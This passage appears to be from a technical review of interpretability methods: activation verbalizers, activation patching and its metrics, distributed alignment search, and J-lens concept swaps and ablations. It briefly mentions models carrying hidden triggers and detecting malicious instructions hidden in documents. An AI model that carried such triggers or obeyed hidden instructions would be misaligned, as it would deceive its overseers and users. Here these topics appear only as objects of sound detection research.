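Besides relations between concepts, a verbalizer may pick up information that an activation stores nonlinearly. But it may miss things that a simpler method finds. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden trigger that a probe can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

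Word lists are easier to check than descriptions. In the J-lens, each word has a fixed direction, so a researcher can trace its score to the activation and remove that direction in an experiment. No phrase in a description corresponds to a known part of the activation, and sampling another description of the same activation can give different details. With an NLA, a researcher can edit a phrase and see how the reconstruction changes. This test isn't possible with activation oracles because they have no reconstructor.

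NLAs require much more compute than a lens. Once a lens is ready, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication. The released NLAs generate about 130 tokens per activation, and the Claude versions generate about 500. Training is also slow. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

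Describing a few well-chosen positions keeps much of the benefit of describing all of them. Torrielli and colleagues looked for descriptions that mention a threat, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. On three of their four datasets, describing 5 percent of positions kept 95.8 percent of the success rate from describing every position. They chose the positions from the structure of the conversation, such as where a message ends and the reply begins, so they didn't need access to the activations to choose them.

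## Copying activations between runs (activation patching)

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the effect on the answer. This tests whether the model uses the information in the activation, whereas a lens or a verbalizer can only suggest what that information is, such as "spider".

### Three runs and a score

The method needs two prompts that lead to different answers. The clean prompt could be the question about the animal that spins webs, which the model answers with "8". The corrupted prompt could ask for the number of legs on the animal that makes honey, which is "6". (Researchers say "corrupted" even when nothing is wrong with the prompt.) Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

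1. Run the clean prompt and record its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute from the new value.

A common way to score the result is the logit difference. Logits are the token scores that the unembedding produces. Here the logit difference $m$ is the score of "8" minus the score of "6". The normalised effect of the patch is

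$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then $E = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75$, so patching this one activation restored three quarters of the difference in $m$ between the clean and corrupted runs.

An effect of 0 means the patch left $m$ unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effect is negative if the patch moves the model further from the clean answer. The score is unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same output. If $m$ is 0.05 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, a shift of only 0.04 gives an effect of 0.8.

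Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where the effects are largest. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, made such maps for 45 short Python programs and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each program had a version in which one small edit made a name or comment disagree with the code, for example by changing "even" to "odd". All four models split both versions into the same number of tokens, so the positions lined up. When the models predicted what a program would output, patching had large effects in three places:

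| Position | Layer where the effect peaked (median) | Size of the effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited words | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The effects at the edited words and the last token are almost guaranteed. The two prompts differ only in the edited words, so replacing those words' vectors before the first layer turns one prompt into the other. The last token's vector after the last layer determines the output, so replacing it there copies the other run's answer.

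The tokens in between are more informative. In one program, the effect appeared at the "0" in the code that tests whether a number is even. The median run had only one such token, counting only those with an effect of at least 0.3. This cut-off partly explains the median of 0.52, but Abdelsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5. When the models wrote unit tests instead, patching also had an effect at tokens the model had just written, peaking around layers 11 to 13.

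### Restoring and destroying information

One can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Patching in a clean activation tests whether it is enough to restore the right answer, while patching in a corrupted one tests whether the model needs the clean activation to keep that answer.

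They illustrate this with a component C that takes its input from two others, A and B:

| What C requires | Restoring only A | Destroying only A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | no effect, because B is still corrupted | breaks the answer |
| A or B | restores the answer | no effect, because B is still clean |

If C needs both A and B, restoring them one at a time misses both, because neither has an effect alone. Destroying them one at a time also misses both if C needs only one of them, because the other is still intact. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, goes slightly too far when it concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, since the information may be in A but have no effect without B.

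Whether restoring an activation is enough to bring back the original answer also depends on what the two prompts have in common. Suppose one component carries the animal and another carries the request for a number of legs. If the corrupted prompt changes only the animal, restoring the animal can bring back "8", because both prompts ask for the number of legs. If the corrupted prompt instead asks for the colour of the animal that makes honey, restoring the animal will at best produce the colour of a spider.

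Restoring a late component can recover the model's answer even if the earlier components that normally feed it are not restored. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Destroying either output breaks the answer. Restoring one output recovers the answer only if it is the neuron's, because its recorded value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. So destroying outputs is better for finding all the parts of this circuit, although it can understate a component's role when others compensate for the loss.

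### From noise to matched prompts

Much of the early interest in patching came from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They added strong random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", instead of writing a second prompt, and then restored clean activations. The effects of restoring them were concentrated in feed-forward blocks in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

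Zhang and Nanda repeated this experiment with 145 pairs of matched prompts, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example. The peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper result.

They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. Some of their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. In clean runs, these heads put 58 percent of their attention on "Mary". If "Mary" replaces the second "John", they attend mainly to "John". With noise on the second "John", they put 26 percent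 of their attention on one name and 21 percent on the other.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that control the name movers. The normalised effect was 1.04 with matched prompts and 0.49 with noise, so restoring these heads didn't fully repair the damage the noise had done.

The choice of words to change also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method detected all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. They recommend using matched prompts where possible and trying several ways of corrupting the prompt.

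### The metric and the size of the patch

Calculating the normalised effect from probabilities instead of logits can give a different result. If "8" and "6" were the only possible tokens, the logit differences in the first example would give "8" a probability of 98 percent in the clean run, 12 percent in the corrupted run and 92 percent in the patched run. The effect would then be 0.93 instead of 0.75, because probabilities barely change with the logit difference once one answer is much more likely than the other.

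This choice affected the evidence about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. With matched prompts, the last token had 4.33 times the effect when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under the second metric. The early emphasis on the last token may therefore be partly due to the metric.

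Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. In the corrupted runs on the John and Mary sentences, the original answer had an average probability of only 3 percent, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Measuring probability therefore missed one of two heads known to harm performance, while measuring the logit difference detected both.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and a patch that damages the model can raise $m$ just by evening out its scores. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two answers separately and comparing several metrics.

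A patch can replace the whole residual-stream vector at a position, or only what one attention head or feed-forward block adds to it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then narrowing the search. Meng and colleagues instead restored several neighbouring feed-forward blocks together. When Zhang and Nanda did this with windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, so the result applies to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

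### Following one connection

An ordinary patch can affect every later component. Path patching sends the change to only one of them. This is possible because each block adds its output to the residual stream. If component A adds a vector $a$ that component B reads, we can change B's input to

$$\tilde{h}_B = h_B - a_{\text{corrupted}} + a_{\text{clean}}$$

while all other components continue to receive the corrupted value. B's new output then travels on through the model.

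Suppose that restoring A raises the logit difference by 3. A might produce the whole increase through B, or it might add 2 directly and 1 through B. Ordinary patching of A gives 3 in both cases. Patching only the direct path from A to the output gives 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching, among other methods, to work out how GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, they missed several of the heads that Wang's team had found. They conclude that path patching and extensive manual inspection were both needed to find the full circuit.

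### Estimating every patch at once

Each patch requires its own run, so a full sweep is expensive. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a 20-token prompt, there are 20,480 combinations of head and position. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects from derivatives:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

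Attribution patching uses activations from the clean and corrupted runs, and gets the derivatives at every layer and position from one backward pass. The J-lens is built from similar derivatives, but it averages them over many prompts and covers the whole vocabulary, whereas attribution patching uses one pair of prompts and one pair of answers.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose $m = \max(0, h - 1)$, where $h$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one. Patching $h$ raises $m$ from 0 to 2, but the slope at $h = 0$ is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. The error tends to grow with the size of the change, so the method suits single heads better than whole residual-stream vectors. It works best as a quick search, with ordinary patches to check the most promising places, but these checks can't recover an effect that the search missed.

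### Testing a stated causal model

Interchange interventions use the same copying operation to test a hypothesis about what an activation represents. Geiger and colleagues developed this approach starting in 2020. The researcher first writes a causal model, which is a small program with named variables. In the causal model for the spider question, the description determines the animal, which determines the number of legs.

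The researcher then claims that a particular activation stores the animal. According to the causal model, copying this activation from the honey prompt into the spider prompt should change the animal to a bee and the answer to "6". The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts and counts how often the network's output matches the prediction.

This pair isn't a strong test, because an activation that stored the answer itself would also produce "6". A better donor prompt would ask for the colour of the animal that makes honey. If the activation stores the animal, the patched run should still produce "6", but if it stores the answer, the run should produce a colour.

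Copying the whole activation could fail this test even if the animal is there, because the activation may also carry the request for a colour. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore copies only part of it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + R^\top (R\,h_{\text{donor}} - R\,h)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few unit-length directions at right angles to one another. Patching replaces the activation's values along these directions with the donor's and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, but not the network, so that the output matches the causal model's predictions as often as possible. Testing on new pairs then shows whether the learned directions generalise. These directions also have to change the answer, whereas a probe only has to predict the animal from the activation.

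### Can a learned subspace mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda object that such a patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but doesn't in ordinary runs. They illustrate this with the three-unit network from the first section, which computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$.

Suppose the input is 5 and the donor's input is 9, and we patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's activation differs from the original by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patch therefore gives

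$$(5, 0, 5) + (2, 2, 0) = (7, 2, 5)$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 5 = 9$, exactly as if the direction stored $x$. This works for every pair of inputs, so testing on new pairs wouldn't reveal a problem. Yet the network normally gets its answer from $h_3$, which the patch leaves at 5. The patch takes its information from $h_1$ and uses it to change $h_2$.

Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately exposes this, because neither patch changes the output on its own. Makelov and colleagues also report examples in language models, both in the task with John and Mary and in factual recall.

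In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples in language models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. Such an illusion also matters less to someone who only wants to control the three-unit network's output, because the misleading direction works as well as $h_3$ for that purpose. But anyone who used that direction to explain how the network normally computes its answer would be wrong, so a high success rate is not enough for tracing a hidden step.

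### Copying from written reasoning

Recent studies have used patching to examine what a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer, and separate work uses it to confirm the order of arithmetic steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models answer each of the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, once with written reasoning and once without. They then copied the activation at a single reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half of the layers.

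| Result on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Average success of patches, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Average success of patches, middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Average success of patches, late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

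The figures above 99 percent are less impressive than they look, because a problem counts as solved if any of its many patches works. If each patch had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 500 patches would work more than 99 percent of the time. The average success rates are more informative, and are still well above the models' accuracy without a patch.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems on Llama and replaced each copied activation with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7 percent still produced the right answer, so the content of the activation matters. This doesn't show that the activation contains the solution, because the patched run still has access to the question. The activation might only switch the model from answering immediately to reasoning step by step.

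Several of the results fit this explanation. On Llama, patches succeeded 62.5 percent of the time when they led the model to write out full reasoning, compared with 10.8 percent when it gave only a final answer. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often than those from the last quarter, at 33.6 and 22.0 percent. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears. The original reasoning miscalculated the number of pears and arrived at 229 fruits. After a patch from the word "find", the model reworked the problem and correctly reached 490. A donor activation from a different problem would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study did not include this control.

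*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) did include it, though on only 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset and one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model solved 65.6 percent of the problems with written reasoning and 31.3 percent without. Dura and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from the run with written reasoning into the run without it, at the position where the model gives its answer. Single heads had little effect, so they selected the most influential heads for each problem and patched them all at once.

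They measured success by how closely the model's next-token probabilities matched those of the run with reasoning. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.69 for completely different ones. Patching lowered the average from 0.387 to 0.242. Activations from a different problem also helped, but less, and random activations did not produce the same improvement. This suggests that the heads carry information about the specific problem as well as something more general about reasoning or the format of the answer.

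Dura and colleagues also set the selected heads to zero while the model wrote its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 65.6 percent to 0. It fell to 37.5 percent when they zeroed randomly chosen heads, and to 12.5 percent when they zeroed heads selected for their response to random activations. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, and the difference between 0 and 12.5 percent is only four problems.

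Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched in the destroying direction. They replaced activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from a run without reasoning, and measured the drop $\Delta_r$ in the log-probability of the answer. For comparison, they patched the same number of randomly chosen other positions, which gave a drop of $\Delta_c$. Apart from adjustments for very small drops, their index is

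$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_r - \Delta_c)}{\Delta_r + \Delta_c}$$

If the drops are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require unstated intermediate steps, the index averaged over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and 0 for Qwen3-4B. The published table gives identical results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, which may be an error, so the comparison between models needs some caution.

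An index near 0 doesn't prove that a model didn't use its reasoning, because information from the reasoning may already have reached later tokens at an earlier layer. If the answer position copies a result from the reasoning at layer 10, patching the reasoning tokens at layer 20 can't change what was copied. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that, in three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1, changing the activations of key reasoning tokens could flip the answer, apparently through the middle layers.

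### What the donor run determines

Patching locates information but doesn't identify it. The main clue to its content is how the two prompts differ, and Heimersheim and Nanda show how to use this clue. For "The Colosseum is in", a donor prompt in Italian helps locate where the model represents the language, while "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it processes the landmark. Patching does not reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and Germany and the other is about Joe Biden and America, patching would miss any component that only establishes that the answer is a country.

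A suitable donor can be hard to write because it should change the property of interest and little else, and its tokens should line up with the original prompt's. For the spider question, the honey prompt changes the animal and the number of legs, but also the description. If patching in an activation from the honey prompt changes the answer from "8" to "6", that activation might carry "bee", "six" or "honey". A donor about the animal's colour can help rule out "six", but no ordinary prompt can change the hidden animal while keeping the description, because the model infers the animal from the description.

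## Changing one named concept inside a layer

One can edit the activation directly, reducing "spider" and increasing "ant", without searching for a donor prompt about another animal. This requires a direction for each concept at the layer being edited. The J-lens provides one for every token in the vocabulary, and probes, sparse autoencoders and individual neurons provide others.

### Three edits

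Let $h$ be the activation and $v$ the direction for a concept. Steering adds a multiple of that direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which doesn't depend on how much of the concept the activation already contains.

Ablation removes the activation's whole component along the direction:

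$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

This is the erasure formula from causal probing.

The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. It uses a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, whose columns are the directions of a source concept, such as "spider", and a target concept, such as "ant". The amounts, called coordinates, are

$$c = V^{+} h$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It gives the pair of numbers for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ comes closest to $h$. If $\sigma(c)$ is the same pair in reverse order, the new activation is

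$$\tilde{h} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2, 0.5, 3)$. The coordinates satisfy $c_s + 0.6\,c_t = 2$ and $0.8\,c_t = 0.5$, so $c = (1.625, 0.625)$. Swapping them gives $0.625\,v_s + 1.625\,v_t = (1.6, 1.3, 0)$. Both directions are zero in the third component, so that component of $h$ stays at 3 and the new activation is $(1.6, 1.3, 3)$.

The dot products of $h$ with the two directions, 2 and 1.6, would not work as amounts. The directions overlap, and dot products count the overlap twice: $2v_s + 1.6v_t$ is $(2.96, 1.28, 0)$, which is more than the activation contains. But dot products are what a lens uses to score tokens, so they show how each edit would change the readout:

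| Edit | New activation | Score for "spider" | Score for "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.5, 3) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Steering, adding $2v_t$ | (3.2, 2.1, 3) | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Ablation of $v_s$ | (0, 0.5, 3) | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Coordinate swap | (1.6, 1.3, 3) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Coordinate swap, double strength | (1.2, 2.1, 3) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Steering towards "ant" also raises the "spider" score, and removing "spider" also removes most of the "ant" score. The swap exchanges the two scores exactly, but only because the two directions have the same length.

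Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler form of the swap:

$$V(\sigma(c) - c) = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

A swap therefore steers the activation away from the source concept and towards the target, with a strength that depends on the activation itself. The change is large if the activation contains much more "spider" than "ant", and close to zero if it contains hardly any of either. At double strength, the coordinates in the example become −0.375 and 2.625, so the amount of "spider" falls below zero.

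Activation patching would have replaced all three numbers with those from another run. In a real model it replaces thousands of numbers, so it also brings in whatever else the donor prompt contains, such as "honey". A swap needs no donor run and changes the activation only within the plane of the two directions. But a swap can create a state that never occurs in ordinary runs, whereas patching copies one the model has produced. How well a swap works also depends on how well the two directions represent their concepts.

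### Exchanging the hidden step

Gurnee and colleagues first checked that the lens showed the hidden concept at intermediate layers. They then swapped it for an alternative at every token position and let the run continue. Repeating a plain exchange at the next layer would put the original amounts back, which is presumably why they describe their swaps as clamped, meaning held at fixed values. These are four of their examples:

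| Prompt | Swap | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | "8" to "6" |
| Couplet whose first line ends in "night" | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" to "morning light" |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" | 大 (big) to 长 (long) |
| Choice between A and B after a good or bad outcome | words for repeating for words for switching, or the reverse | A to B, or B to A |

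A swap can do more than make the model say the new word. In the couplet, it changed the next word from "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, so the planned ending affected the words leading up to it. In the last example, the model had chosen A in the previous round and had to reply with a single letter. It never wrote "repeat" or "switch", but swapping these concepts reversed its choice in both directions.

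Gurnee and colleagues tested this systematically on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely next token. The swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap between Haiku and the other two is eight prompts, too few to conclude much about the effect of model size.

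Does a successful swap show that the model reasons in two steps? Nanda's review, which also appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses, considers a simpler explanation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might register something generally French, register separately that the question wants a capital city, and add the two:

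$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + v_{\text{capital}}$$

A simpler explanation is that "France" and "Paris" are both stand-ins for the same French component. Swapping "France" for "China" would then produce "Beijing", even though the model never used the country to look up its capital. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in the Claude models. If it were true, swapping either word should work about equally well at any given layer, but in some layers swapping the country worked much better. The explanation remains plausible for Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better.

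Some swaps may fail because the directions are imprecise. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens to matter more for editing than for reading, and an example shows why. Suppose the model represents a concept along a unit vector $u$, and the lens's estimate is a unit vector $v$ whose cosine with $u$ is 0.8. Reading still works, because an activation equal to $u$ gets 80 percent of the maximum score. But ablating $v$ from that activation leaves $u - 0.8v$, which retains 36 percent of the concept when measured along $u$. Subtracting $1.25v$ instead would remove everything along $u$, but it would leave a vector perpendicular to $u$ and three quarters as long as the original activation.

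The J-lens directions still changed the answer substantially more often, on all three models, than the logit-lens and tuned-lens directions that Gurnee and colleagues tried in the same swaps. For names longer than one token, they used the template lens. Swapping its direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Edits to the first tokens of the two names could not produce this change.

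### One edit, many questions

A swap that works on one question might rely on something peculiar to that question. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts. When they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a fourth question about the currency, which the model answered with "Yuan".

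The experiment tests an idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain's specialised processes share information by placing it in a common workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic argues that if each type of question drew on its own copy of the country concept, the edit could have changed at most one answer. This assumes that the copies would lie along different directions. The swap covered every token position, so it would have changed all separate copies that lay along the same direction. The result is therefore better evidence for a shared format than for a single shared copy.

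The full test used four categories with four items each, and four questions per category, such as the capital or the continent for countries. Swapping each item for each of the other three in its category gives 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. The correct answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of these swaps, and in 101 at double strength.

| Category | Successful swaps at normal strength |
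|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, mostly months |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer to the original question and ranked the new answer somewhat lower. This suggests that many of these edits were too weak and did little damage to the rest of the computation.

Swaps worked better when the original concept was more strongly present. Gurnee and colleagues measured this strength for each item as the cosine between the unedited activations and the item's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. The simplified formula predicts that concept strength affects the swap, because the size of the edit is proportional to $c_s - c_t$ and is therefore small when both amounts are near zero.

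The complete failure on number words has two possible explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for words such as "three". Swapping numbers that the model had computed partway through an arithmetic problem did change its answers, so the explanation can't apply to numbers in general.

### Which part of a concept's representation does the work

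The experiments so far show that J-lens directions can change answers, but other directions for the same concepts might do so just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built difference-of-means probes without using the J-lens. For "China", they collected prompts with different implicit references to the country and different questions about it, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. Varying the prompts is meant to leave only what they have in common.

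They then used sparse decomposition to split each probe's direction into a J-space part, built from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. Because variance scales with the square of length, this part is about a third as long as the whole probe.

They swapped one intermediate concept for another on 90 two-hop prompts, along each part separately. They made a similar comparison on a simpler task, in which the model had to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For this task, they took vectors from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, split them using 16 J-lens vectors, and scaled every edit to the same size.

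| | Two-hop questions | Naming an item |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part's share of the variance | 10–15% | 6–7% |
| Success means that the new answer is | first | in the top five |
| Swap along the J-lens vectors themselves | 60% | 88% |
| Swap along the J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Swap along the remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Same, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

In both tasks, the smaller part of the representation has the larger effect. This is less surprising in the naming task, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output. In the two-hop questions, the model outputs "Beijing" rather than "China", so the edit has to pass through another step before it affects the output.

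The remainder may have an effect because later layers read it and write "China" back into the J-space. The last row tests this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by setting the J-space coordinates related to the concept to their values from the unedited run. The remainder's success rate then fell from 28 to 6 percent, which suggests that most of its effect passes through the J-space.

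The drop to 6 percent probably overstates how much of the effect passes through the J-space, because holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength. Later layers then receive the original concept from the J-space and the new one from the remainder, and the original could outweigh the new one even if some components do read the remainder directly.

The test also doesn't show what the other 85 to 90 percent of the probe contains. It may hold information about China that the model needs for other tasks, or traces of the prompts that survived the averaging. Since nearly 40 percent of the swaps along the J-space part failed too, these 25 vectors don't capture everything the model uses to reach its answer.

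Naming experiments also show that a J-lens direction does more than make the model likely to say the corresponding word. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have injected a thought into its activations, and steered towards a concept such as "lightning" while it processed the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. But it didn't write "lightning" elsewhere in its reply, so the edit had a strong effect only where the model had to say what it had detected.

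### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named but not the language in which it continued the passage. In further tasks on the same eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, and the swap changed the model's answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour". When they asked about the currency before the euro, the swap changed the answer from the peseta to the franc. When they inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text and asked whether the passage changed language partway through, the model said yes with or without the swap.

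When a question required the name of the language or a fact about it, the model's answer matched the swapped-in language in nearly every trial. The swap largely did not affect how the model continued the text or whether it noticed the foreign sentence.

The swap covered only the question tokens and left the passage unedited, so attention could still retrieve everything about the Spanish text from those earlier positions, including its vocabulary and grammar. The experiment shows that the model doesn't rely on "Spanish" at the question tokens to write Spanish, but "Spanish" might still play a part at the passage tokens.

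A second experiment edited every position. The model read a passage whose lines broke at a regular width, and had to do one of three things:

| Task | Where the lens showed numbers | Output | Output after swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | nowhere | breaks the line at about the right width | no change |
| Give the number of characters in a line | at 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
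| Give the first letter of that number | at still more positions | "F" | "S" |

This swap exchanged several numbers at once, which requires only more columns in $V$ and a longer permutation $\sigma$. Over 11 passages, the answers to the two questions reliably changed to match the swap, but the line breaks did not.

The model must track the line's length to break it correctly, so the information exists somewhere in the model in all three tasks. But when the model is only continuing the text, the lens shows no numbers, and swapping two amounts that are both close to zero changes almost nothing, so the unchanged line breaks add little to what the readout had already shown. The other two rows give stronger evidence, because there the count appears in the J-space once the question requires it and then affects the answer.

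Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use the J-space to report information and to apply it flexibly, while well-practised tasks bypass it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see the same division between deliberate and routine processing in humans. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and an experiment could sort tasks into the two groups but not test the claim.

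### Removing the strongest directions

A broader test is to ablate whatever the J-space contains and see which abilities remain. At every token position, over a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They exempted any token among the unedited run's ten most likely outputs, because removing "8" would stop the model from answering "8". The light, medium and heavy versions of the edit differ in how many layers they cover.

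Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, it changed the next-word prediction much less at most positions. Where the prediction did change, the original prediction had often depended on something the text implied but did not state, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The edited model still wrote fluently but gave a more generic continuation.

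They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5, unedited, for comparison:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even in the heavy version | multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Scores well below those of Haiku 4.5 | two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, trivia questions, writing sonnets |
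| Much smaller with written reasoning than without | grade-school mathematics, tested both ways |

The mathematics result fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate steps. A model that writes out its steps can read them back from the text, so it has less need to keep them in its activations.

Another possible explanation for the rest of the table is that ablation might interfere with finding words rather than with reasoning. In every task in the first row, the answer is one of a few labels or already appears in the prompt, whereas the tasks in the second row all require the model to produce the answer itself. Sparing the ten most likely outputs protects the next word, but not words that the model is preparing to write several tokens later. The mathematics problems count against this explanation, because the model could still write out solutions, which also requires producing a lot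 of text.

Trivia questions don't clearly fit either description of the J-space. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve it, yet trivia scores fell sharply. Some trivia questions take more than one step, which could account for part of the drop.

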